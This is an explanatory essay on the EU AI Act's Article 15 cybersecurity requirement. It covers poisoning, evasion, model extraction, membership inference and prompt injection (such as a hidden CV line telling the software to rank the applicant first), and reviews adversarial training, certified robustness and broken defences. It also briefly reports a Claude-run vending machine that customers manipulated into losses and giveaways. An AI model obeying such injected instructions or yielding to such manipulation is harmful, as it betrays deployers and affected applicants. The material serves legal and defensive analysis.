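# Immature defences against AI-specific attacks and compliance with the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

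## What the AI Act requires and which attacks it names

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its detailed duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who may borrow money. Article 15 sets a cybersecurity duty: these systems must withstand attempts to manipulate them, including attacks that exploit the peculiarities of machine learning, such as inputs that trick a trained model or false records slipped into its training data. Engineers have few proven defences against many of these attacks and have not agreed on a test for whether a defence is good enough. A company may therefore have to meet a legal requirement without knowing of any technique that reliably does so, and the authority that checks its work may have no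 agreed test to apply.

### Models and systems

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that gets its behaviour from examples. For a model that scores loan applications, developers choose the function's general form, y = f(x, θ), where x is the application (income, debts, years in the current job), y is the predicted chance that the borrower will default, and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start at arbitrary values. In training, a program runs the function over thousands of past loans, compares each prediction with whether the borrower defaulted, and shifts the parameters slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After many rounds, the developers fix the parameters and the bank starts to feed in new applications. Any rule the model follows, such as "refuse anyone with three missed payments", is implicit in θ rather than written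 by a developer, so an engineer cannot look for holes by reading the parameters line by line.

An attacker can target any part of that formula. Manipulating x may push the score to the wrong side of the threshold. Manipulating the training data produces a different θ. Someone who can submit many applications and see the scores y may be able to infer θ or identify the people whose loans were in the training data.

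The bank's AI system includes the model, a web form, user accounts, a database, a threshold above which the software refuses a loan and perhaps a loan officer who looks at the doubtful cases. The Act's high-risk rules apply to this whole system. The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. The list covers 68 terms, including "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" or "cybersecurity".

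A defence can apply to the model itself or to the system around it. Training the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them is a model-level measure. System-level measures include limiting how many loan applications one account may submit and having a person check every large loan.

### High-risk systems and their providers

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example for products, and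 exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples of sensitive uses.

Both routes into the high-risk class have exceptions. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and a provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning. For products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. Its draft, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification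 of high-risk AI systems*, was open for public comment until 23 July.

The system's provider must secure it. A provider is a company, public body or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If a software firm sells the loan system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is a "deployer", which has lighter duties. If the bank instead orders the system from a contractor and runs it under its own name, the bank is the provider.

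Providers often build on models trained by others, but they are still responsible for the finished system. The Act requires them to agree in writing with these suppliers on the information, technical access and help they need to comply, and the 2026 amendment added a fine for breaching that duty. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that starts from a freely downloaded image classifier may therefore have nobody to ask about its training data, even though Article 15 lists tampering with pre-trained models among the attacks it covers.

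### From requirement to standard

In EU product law, a rule like Article 15 is an essential requirement. It sets out the required result in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks the European standardisation bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and if it accepts their work, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a full harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards bring this benefit, and the codes of practice for general-purpose models do not. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to show for itself that its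 system meets the requirements.

The provider makes that argument in the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the requirements before it is marketed. For some systems, the assessment involves a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a public authority. Among the Annex III uses, this currently applies only to biometric systems, so a provider of CV-sorting software, for example, assesses its own system.

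The cybersecurity standard is still a draft, so it does not yet give a presumption of conformity. iTeh Standards sells the draft as *prEN 18282* (2026), titled "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards that the Commission requested for high-risk systems. It covers quality management and was published well behind schedule. The others were still in preparation.

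Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the security of products with digital elements. If such a system fulfils that law's conditions, it also counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. The EU's amending regulation wrote this rule into the AI Act itself, and a recital restates the limit.

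### Article 15, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it consistently throughout their lifecycle. The paragraph sets no numerical threshold, and the Act does not define "appropriate". The lifecycle requirement is demanding because a system that resisted every known attack when it was sold can fall below the required level a year later, even if the system is unchanged, once a researcher publishes a new attack.

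Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't mention cybersecurity, so the Commission has no clear mandate to encourage ways of measuring resistance to attack, although it could presumably include them under "other relevant performance metrics".

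Robustness, the subject of paragraph 4, concerns errors and faults that arise without anybody's ill will, and there a system must be "as resilient as possible". Cybersecurity, in paragraph 5, concerns deliberate acts. (*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is a conference paper on the legal difficulties of both.)

Under the first sentence of paragraph 5, a high-risk system must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit its vulnerabilities to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The requirement is not qualified here by the words "as possible". But resilience is weaker than immunity, since in ordinary usage a resilient system can be harmed and recover.

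A hacker with a stolen password is plainly unauthorised. It is less clear whether the term covers a loan applicant who fills in the bank's own form but chooses her answers to fool the model, because the bank has invited her to use the form. The more sensible reading is that "unauthorised" refers to the manipulation rather than the access. Otherwise, many manipulated inputs would fall outside the paragraph that names them, because they are submitted through permitted channels. The wording also fits badly with theft of information, since somebody who extracts training data from a model alters neither its use nor its outputs. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is wider. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it also covers third parties who compromise a system's "security properties", and it mentions an attack that reveals whose data was used in training. Recitals guide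 the interpretation of a law without creating duties, but this one makes it hard to argue that the requirement excludes leaks.

The Act also requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and it defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An engineer can estimate the probability of a mechanical fault from past failures, but the probability of an attack depends on what an attacker stands to gain and how much effort the attack takes, and both can change quickly. The same text classifier may need little protection when it sorts applications for a small firm and much more once thousands of applicants share ways to beat it. How far the "state of the art" limits what a provider must do is a separate legal question.

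The last sentence covers "AI specific vulnerabilities", a term whose scope lawyers and engineers dispute. Solutions for these must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" certain attacks. The Act does not explain the five verbs, but a provider of CV-sorting software that learns from recruiters' past decisions could read them roughly as follows. The provider screens new records before training (prevent) and watches for sudden shifts in the scores (detect). If it finds one, it switches the ranking off so recruiters can read the applications themselves (respond), then retrains the model from a clean copy of the data (resolve). Throughout, it caps the influence of any single source of records (control for).

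The wording does not rely on prevention alone, since four of the five verbs make sense even when an attack succeeds. "Where appropriate" lets a provider leave a measure out, but the provider can hardly do so without explanation, because its technical documentation has to demonstrate that the system complies. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article omits both points, shortening the passage to "measures to prevent cyber-attacks", and notes that such summaries have no legal force.

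### The attacks on the list

Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change how the resulting model behaves. For example, some spam filters learn from their users' reports. Spammers who control enough accounts can gradually train such a filter to let their messages through by reporting them as legitimate, without breaking into the system.

In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the provider then builds on. Suppose a company builds software for checking identity documents on top of an image model it found online. If somebody has altered that model to accept any document bearing a particular small mark, the finished product may inherit the weakness even though the company's own data are clean.

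Evasion targets a model after it has been trained. The attacker gives it an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make it err. For instance, a man might wear spectacle frames printed with a pattern that makes a camera system searching a crowd for him mistake him for somebody else. A human guard would notice the odd glasses but still recognise his face.

A confidentiality attack extracts information about the training data or the model from the system's outputs. Recital 76 mentions one such attack, membership inference. For example, an outsider could conclude from a hospital diagnostic model's response to a patient's details that her record was in the training data, and so that she was treated for the illness. *The risk of unreliable standards*, an article on a draft of the Act, describes another, model extraction, in which the attacker reproduces a near-equivalent of somebody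 else's model by observing its predictions or response times. A lender could copy a rival's credit-scoring model in this way without seeing its code.

The last item on the list, "model flaws", differs from the others because a flaw is a weakness, not an attack. For example, a model that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background is flawed whether or not anyone exploits it. The Act does not define the phrase, which may serve as a catch-all.

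Article 15's list of attacks does not name prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model will process, so that the model departs from its intended use. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in her CV telling the software to rank her first. One can argue that such a CV falls under the listed category of inputs designed to make the model err, and since the list only sets out what solutions must include, the omission does not put prompt injection outside Article 15.

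### Dates and fines

Article 15 does not yet bind any provider. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards were late and national authorities were not in place. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release. The Council followed on 29 June. Their presidents signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

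Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including those in Article 15, where the sector's law protects people at least as well.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model of AI system before the relevant date may keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that wants to retrain an older system against a newly discovered attack will therefore have to determine whether the retraining is a significant change, which would make the system subject to the full set of obligations.

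Providers that breach their obligations, which include making sure that the system meets Article 15, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

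### The Joint Research Centre's four principles

The gap between this requirement and the available defences was visible before the Act was final. In September 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, set out the problem in the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023). It offered four guiding principles:

1. The Act is about AI systems, so the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole and only indirectly to the model inside it.
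2. To comply, a provider has to carry out a security risk assessment that starts from the design of the particular system and leads to measures against the risks it finds.
3. Securing an AI system takes an integrated and continuous effort, which joins proven cybersecurity practice to controls specific to AI.
4. The state of the art for securing AI models has limits.

The JRC concluded from these that a system whose model nobody can fully secure may still comply, provided that other measures effectively reduce the risk. But it wrote that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies.

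The JRC was analysing the Commission's 2021 proposal, so its principles are advice on a draft and have no legal force. The first principle still fits the final text, which addresses systems throughout. But the final Article 15(5) also lists specific attacks on the model and its training data, and requires measures against them where appropriate. A provider therefore cannot simply add protections around a weak model and leave those attacks out of its risk assessment.

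## What makes a vulnerability AI-specific

Article 15(5) refers to "system vulnerabilities" in its first sentence and to "AI specific vulnerabilities" in its last. The Act defines neither term, and the European Union did not change the article when it amended the Act in 2026.

If a weakness is AI-specific, a provider has to consider measures of all five kinds, from prevention to control. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only AI-specific weaknesses and leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. Even if the Commission accepted the standard, following it would give a provider no presumption of conformity for those parts. The draft defines "conventional cybersecurity" as cybersecurity that is not AI-specific, so the definition doesn't help providers tell the two apart.

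### The replacement test

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) treats AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities. Under its proposed test, a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a non-AI model, while leaving the rest of the system unchanged, would eliminate it.

The test requires some idea of a non-AI model. Recital 12 of the Act provides one by excluding from the definition of AI any system that merely carries out rules written entirely by people. For the bank's loan system, the replacement could be a points table that a credit officer wrote by hand, adding points for income and subtracting them for each missed payment.

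Suppose the bank accepts photographs of payslips, and the program that unpacks the image files has a memory bug that lets an attacker take over the server with a malformed file. The points table needs the payslips too, so the bug remains after the swap. It is therefore not AI-specific, but it is still a system vulnerability that the provider must deal with under the first sentence of paragraph 5.

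A sticker that makes a camera system read a stop sign as a speed limit is a common example of evasion. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, so the example only illustrates the test. If an engineer replaces the trained model with hand-written rules that look for a red octagon, the sticker stops working, which makes the weakness AI-specific. But tape along the sign's edge might fool the rules too. The replacement therefore removes the vulnerability if it is described as "this pattern flips the answer", but not if it is described as "somebody can tamper with a sign so that the software misreads it". The narrower description seems better, because an engineer can find the weak spot in a hand-written rule by reading it but cannot do that with a trained model.

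Stolen model weights (the parameters θ) are harder to classify. If an intruder copies them from a badly protected server, the vulnerability can be seen as conventional, because the server would still have the same flaw if a points table replaced the model, and the intruder would copy the table instead. But the stolen weights also let the intruder study the model at leisure and prepare inputs that fool it, a danger that exists only because the system relies on a trained model. The result of the test therefore depends on whether "vulnerability" means the flaw that let the intruder in or what the intruder can do afterwards.

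The replacement test also gives different results for two confidentiality attacks, a category that Article 15 lists under AI-specific vulnerabilities. Membership inference passes because a hand-written table has no training data to reveal. Model extraction fails because a rival can also copy a non-AI scoring system by querying it. If the points table adds up ten weighted answers and the software displays the exact total, eleven well-chosen applications are enough to work out the whole formula. Taken literally, the test would therefore exclude an attack that belongs on the Act's list, so a provider would be unwise to rely on it for model extraction.

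Prompt injection is AI-specific because removing the language model removes the weakness, even though ordinary software can have a related one. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that someone has slipped into a data field. Both attacks exploit software that receives instructions and data through the same channel. But if a CV-sorting program simply looks for listed qualifications, a hidden sentence telling it to rank the applicant first has no effect.

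People who build AI systems also disagree about what is specific to AI. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. They asked four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research whether each requirement chiefly addressed a risk specific to AI, a management process or documentation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the raters reached 0.73 for documentation, 0.66 for processes and 0.61 for AI-specific risks. They came from one institution and had practised with a shared codebook, so a mixed group of lawyers and engineers might well agree less. The study concerned requirements rather than individual vulnerabilities, but the judgement is similar.

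### Deliberate and accidental causes

A weakness can pass the replacement test without being a cybersecurity problem. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly in contrast from the training data, and the diagnostic model starts to miss fractures. The model's dependence on its training data would disappear if the model were removed, but there was no attack, so Nolte and colleagues count this as a robustness problem under paragraph 4. If an insider altered the machine's settings to cause wrong diagnoses, the same weakness would be a cybersecurity problem under paragraph 5.

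Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for a system's ability to withstand attacks, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so most of the literature on "adversarial robustness" concerns what the Act calls cybersecurity. Lawyers use the word this way too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) applies it to systems that keep working as intended while people deliberately try to subvert their safeguards. If a provider follows its engineers' usage and files its adversarial test results under "robustness", the cybersecurity part of its documentation may look empty.

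The cause of an error can also be impossible to establish. Accidental mud and an attacker's paint may lead a camera system to the same wrong reading, and the log will show only the image and the answer. Yet the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults and "resilient" to attacks. The duty against attacks is stricter if "as possible" is a concession to the limits of engineering, but the duty against faults is stricter if it means doing everything feasible.

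Neither reading fits easily with paragraph 1, which requires an "appropriate" level of both, and it would be odd if the law tolerated more errors from paint than from mud, or the reverse. The difference in wording therefore probably matters less than it seems. It may matter more in practice that paragraph 4 calls for "technical and organisational measures" while paragraph 5 mentions only "technical solutions". A provider could argue that staff training and reporting procedures are optional as defences against attackers. The draft standard also covers organisational solutions, which suggests its drafters did not take that view.

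The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 complicates the division. It defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and others from cyber threats, and a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm them. A flood in a server room or a faulty software update therefore counts as a cyber threat. The conflict that Nolte and colleagues identify arises because Article 42(2) of the AI Act links the two laws. A high-risk system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them.

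The AI Act's text fits a narrower meaning of "cybersecurity" better than one shared by both laws, since Article 15 covers accidents in a separate paragraph and Recital 76 describes cybersecurity in terms of "malicious third parties". If the meaning were the same in both laws, cybersecurity would include accidental failures, and paragraph 4 would lose much of its separate purpose. Under the narrower meaning, the certificate may cover protection against floods and faults for which Article 42(2) grants no presumption of conformity. The narrower meaning also limits the newer route through the Cyber Resilience Act, which extends only to Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer using this route would still have to show separately that its diagnostic model can cope with a new X-ray machine.

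### "Model flaws"

Most items in Article 15's list, including data poisoning and evasion, are established research topics, but Nolte and colleagues find no counterpart for "model flaws" in machine-learning research. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

Taken literally, "model flaws" would include what the rest of the article already covers. A model that classifies 95% of images correctly has some flaw that accounts for the other 5%, and a duty to take measures against every such flaw would turn each ordinary error into a cybersecurity failure. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this by recording the item as "exploitation of model flaws", and the introduction to the draft standard uses the same wording. On this reading, the husky classifier that relies on snow in the background raises a cybersecurity issue only when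 somebody could gain by adding snow to a picture. That fits a paragraph about deliberate acts, but it makes the phrase largely redundant, because the paragraph's first sentence already covers the exploitation of any system vulnerability. The draft standard nonetheless gives model flaws their own clause, with a heading for each of the five verbs.

### "Unauthorised third parties"

A licensed user who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's restrictions exploits an AI-specific weakness under any version of the replacement test, because a program with fixed menus cannot be manipulated this way. But paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and this user has a contract and authorised access. Even if "unauthorised" refers to the manipulation rather than the access, the user may not be a third party.

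In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues read the duty as covering "users or third parties" who try to get round a system's safeguards. They also describe a case that shows why this coverage is useful. The AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run an office vending machine, and when the system moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Users could easily manipulate its decisions with only the access any customer has. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but software as easy to manipulate would cause real harm in a benefits office, whether or not the person manipulating it had an account.

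The wording still counts against such a broad reading. The Act deals with users elsewhere, by requiring providers to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse and deployers to follow the instructions for use. The draft standard's definition of cybersecurity, adapted from Recital 76, refers to "malicious third parties", which hardly describes someone who tests a chatbot's limits out of curiosity. A workable middle position would include anyone who makes the system do what the deployer has not permitted, such as an applicant or an employee acting on their own account, but exclude the deployer itself. An employer that deliberately steers its own CV-sorting software towards younger applicants is breaking other rules, but is hard to describe as a third party to its own system.

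### Comparing the lists

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and can control. It separates predictive AI, such as a credit-scoring model, from generative AI, which produces text or images. For both, an attacker may want to disrupt the service, corrupt its results or extract private information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds "misuse enablement", which means getting round the restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. The attacker is the system's primary user in a direct prompting attack, while in indirect prompt injection the attacker controls a document or web page that the system will read.

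| Matter | Article 15(5) | Vassilev and colleagues | CEN and CENELEC's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Training data | Training data, and data used in operation or retrieval |
| Model poisoning | Pre-trained components | Also corrupted updates during joint training | A separate clause |
| Adversarial examples | Any input designed to cause a mistake | Inputs similar to the original | Inputs with a "small perturbation" |
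| Leaks | "Confidentiality attacks", undefined | "Privacy compromise" | Includes hidden system instructions |
| Prompt injection | Not named | Direct and indirect | Direct and indirect |

Some attacks in NIST's taxonomy fit none of the Act's items. For example, when several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of patient records, one participant may send corrupted updates without tampering with any training record or pre-trained component. In an energy-latency attack, the inputs make a model slow or costly to run without causing errors. Both attacks still fall under the general duty of resilience because they affect the system's outputs or performance, but a provider that uses the Act's list as a checklist would miss them.

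The draft standard fills some of these gaps, but some of its definitions overlap. Planting a document with hidden instructions in the files that a hospital chatbot searches counts as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The draft also defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. A long conversation that gradually gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions fits the Act's wording, because it is designed to make the model err, but not the draft's, because it isn't a small change to a normal input.

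Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic objection about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They argue that the Act's list covers tampering at particular points, while an attacker may lead an agent to do harm through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. Adding more attacks to the list would not help much against this, because a provider would have to examine whole sequences of actions.

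### The cost of an open list

Schnitzer and colleagues describe the risks they extracted from the Act, including the attacks named in Article 15, as a minimum set and leave the provider to find the rest through its risk management under Article 9. Because the list is open, it can cover prompt injection without an amendment to the Act, but the provider has no point at which its search for risks is complete.

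Providers have a large literature to search. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks and defences posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and they do not claim that their terminology is exhaustive. Nolte and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every attack. Article 9 covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks that can be reasonably mitigated through design, development or adequate technical information. But what is reasonably foreseeable changes with each publication, and a small firm selling CV-sorting software has to judge which of several thousand papers a competent provider should have noticed.

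The firm can record where it looked, which attacks it tried and why it set others aside. It cannot prove that it has found every vulnerability, and after an incident the successful attack will seem more foreseeable than it did before. A cautious provider may therefore keep paying for tests with little idea whether they reduce its legal exposure, while a less careful competitor tests only for the five items in the Act and treats its search as complete.

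## Why defences against manipulated inputs are hard to measure

Defences against evasion are hard to measure, even though evasion should be the easiest attack on Article 15's list to test. A tester feeds manipulated inputs to a finished model and counts the errors, whereas a model trained on poisoned data may pass every ordinary test. But researchers have repeatedly published defences that scored well and then failed against the next team's attack. A provider that relies on such a score can't tell whether its model resists attacks or was only tested against weak ones.

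### A change within a budget

Let f(x, θ) be the answer that a model with parameters θ gives to an input x, and let y be the correct answer. An evasion attack on x succeeds if the attacker finds a change d such that

f(x + d, θ) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ e

where ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the budget, the largest change that the tester allows. Without a budget the definition would be useless, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error.

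Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an input in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value in the input. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it also grows with the number of values that the attacker alters. For images whose red, green and blue pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm. This lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which most people would not notice.

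In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) specify precisely what a model should resist by defining the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. They chose changes that roughly preserve how the input looks to a person, and left better measures of similarity to future research.

A perturbation budget that suits photographs may make no sense elsewhere. A loan applicant cannot shift every field of her application by 3%. She may be able to overstate her income but not change her record of missed payments, which the bank gets from a credit agency. A man wearing patterned glasses changes a few hundred pixels of his image completely and leaves the rest unchanged. For reasons like these, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness depends on which aspect of performance has to stay stable and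 which changes the system has to withstand, so it is not a fixed property of a system. A good score at 8/255 is therefore evidence about only a small part of what Article 15 covers.

### Adversarial training

The best-known model-level measure against evasion is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, it works like this:

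1. The training program takes a batch of ordinary images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, it searches within the budget for the change that most increases the model's error.
3. It adjusts θ to reduce the error on the changed images, keeping the correct labels.
4. It moves on to the next batch and searches afresh, because the old changes may no longer fool the adjusted model.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for the parameters that solve

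min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(f(x + d, θ), y) ]

where L, the loss, is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. This is expensive. If the search for each change takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual, and Mądry and colleagues found that the model also has to be considerably larger.

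If the inner search always found the worst possible change, a loss near zero would guarantee that no allowed attack could succeed. But the search follows the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each input value, and it may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

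They reported the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their best model reached 46% against an attacker who knew its parameters, and more than 64% against attackers who did not and had to prepare their images on a different model. The model and budget were the same, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the tester also reports what the attacker knew.

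### Upper and lower bounds

Testing a model against an attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness, because further attacks can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it err on 300 of those 900. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. For the other 600 images, the tester knows only that this attack found no change that fooled the model. A better attack might succeed on another 150 and lower the figure to 45%.

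A mathematical certificate works from the other side. It proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a particular image, whatever method the attacker uses. If a tester can certify 350 correctly classified images, robust accuracy is at least 35%. The true figure then satisfies

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

and in this example lies somewhere between 35% and 45%.

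The two bounds are rarely close for a useful model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one CIFAR-10 model with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robustness is known to within half a percentage point. But the network is small and classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. Larger networks are much harder to analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wrote that no exact method had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Their own method avoids the problem by changing the classifier.

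### A worked example of a certificate

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that is easier to reason about. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. A small malicious change has little effect on the vote because the noise is much larger.

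Let p₁ be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change as long as the Euclidean size of d is below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Take σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.9. The runner-up has at most the remaining 0.1, and Φ⁻¹ gives 1.2816 and −1.2816 for these two probabilities. The certified radius is then 0.125 × 2.5632, which is the same as 0.25 × 1.2816, or 0.32.

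The proof considers the worst-case classifier consistent with p₁ = 0.9. For that classifier, a change of size s reduces the winning probability to Φ(1.2816 − s/0.25), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z. The winning probability is still 0.685 at s = 0.2 but falls to 0.5 at s = 0.32, and beyond that another answer could win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

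Protection against changes of up to 0.32 covers only a very small change to each value if the attacker spreads the change evenly across the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each can move by 0.32 / √150,528 = 0.0008, about a fifth of one of the 255 brightness steps. If the attacker instead puts the whole change into one colour value of one pixel, that value can move by about 82 steps.

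Suppose somebody puts a sticker in the scene that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each colour value there by 0.5. The sticker takes up less than 1% of the image, but it alters 1,200 values, and the size of the change is √(1,200 × 0.25) = 17.3. That is 54 times the certified radius, so the certificate gives no assurance either way about whether the sticker will fool the model.

Testing more noisy copies would not close this gap. The software has to estimate p₁ by sampling, and even if all of 100,000 noisy copies produced the same answer, it could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. To certify a change of 17.3 from the same sample, σ would have to be about 4.5, several times the range from darkest to brightest, and the noise would hide the picture completely.

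Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of images, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a provider that wanted the guarantee would have to sell that version instead of the original and run the model many times for each decision.

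Certificates are therefore real proofs, but they cover a kind of attack that few criminals would choose. Providers mostly have to rely on testing to assess defences against stickers and patterned spectacles.

### How published defences failed

Much of what researchers know about testing defences comes from three studies that attacked ones built by others. The studies are old for this field, and they are now useful for the mistakes they uncovered.

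In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them. Six did markedly worse than believed even against a strong attack that was not tailored to the detector. Against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, five added no robustness, three added only a little, and two helped only on simple images.

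One of the ten detectors shows how misleading a score can be. Researchers had trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put adversarial examples in a separate category. It caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner made without regard to the detector. When they designed their attack to evade the detector as well, it succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger.

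A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out those that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine worked mainly by making the gradient useless, for example by adding steps with no usable slope or by randomising the input. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed, but the inputs that fooled the models still existed. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that worked around the missing gradient, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one in part. The other two relied on adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues held up roughly as claimed.

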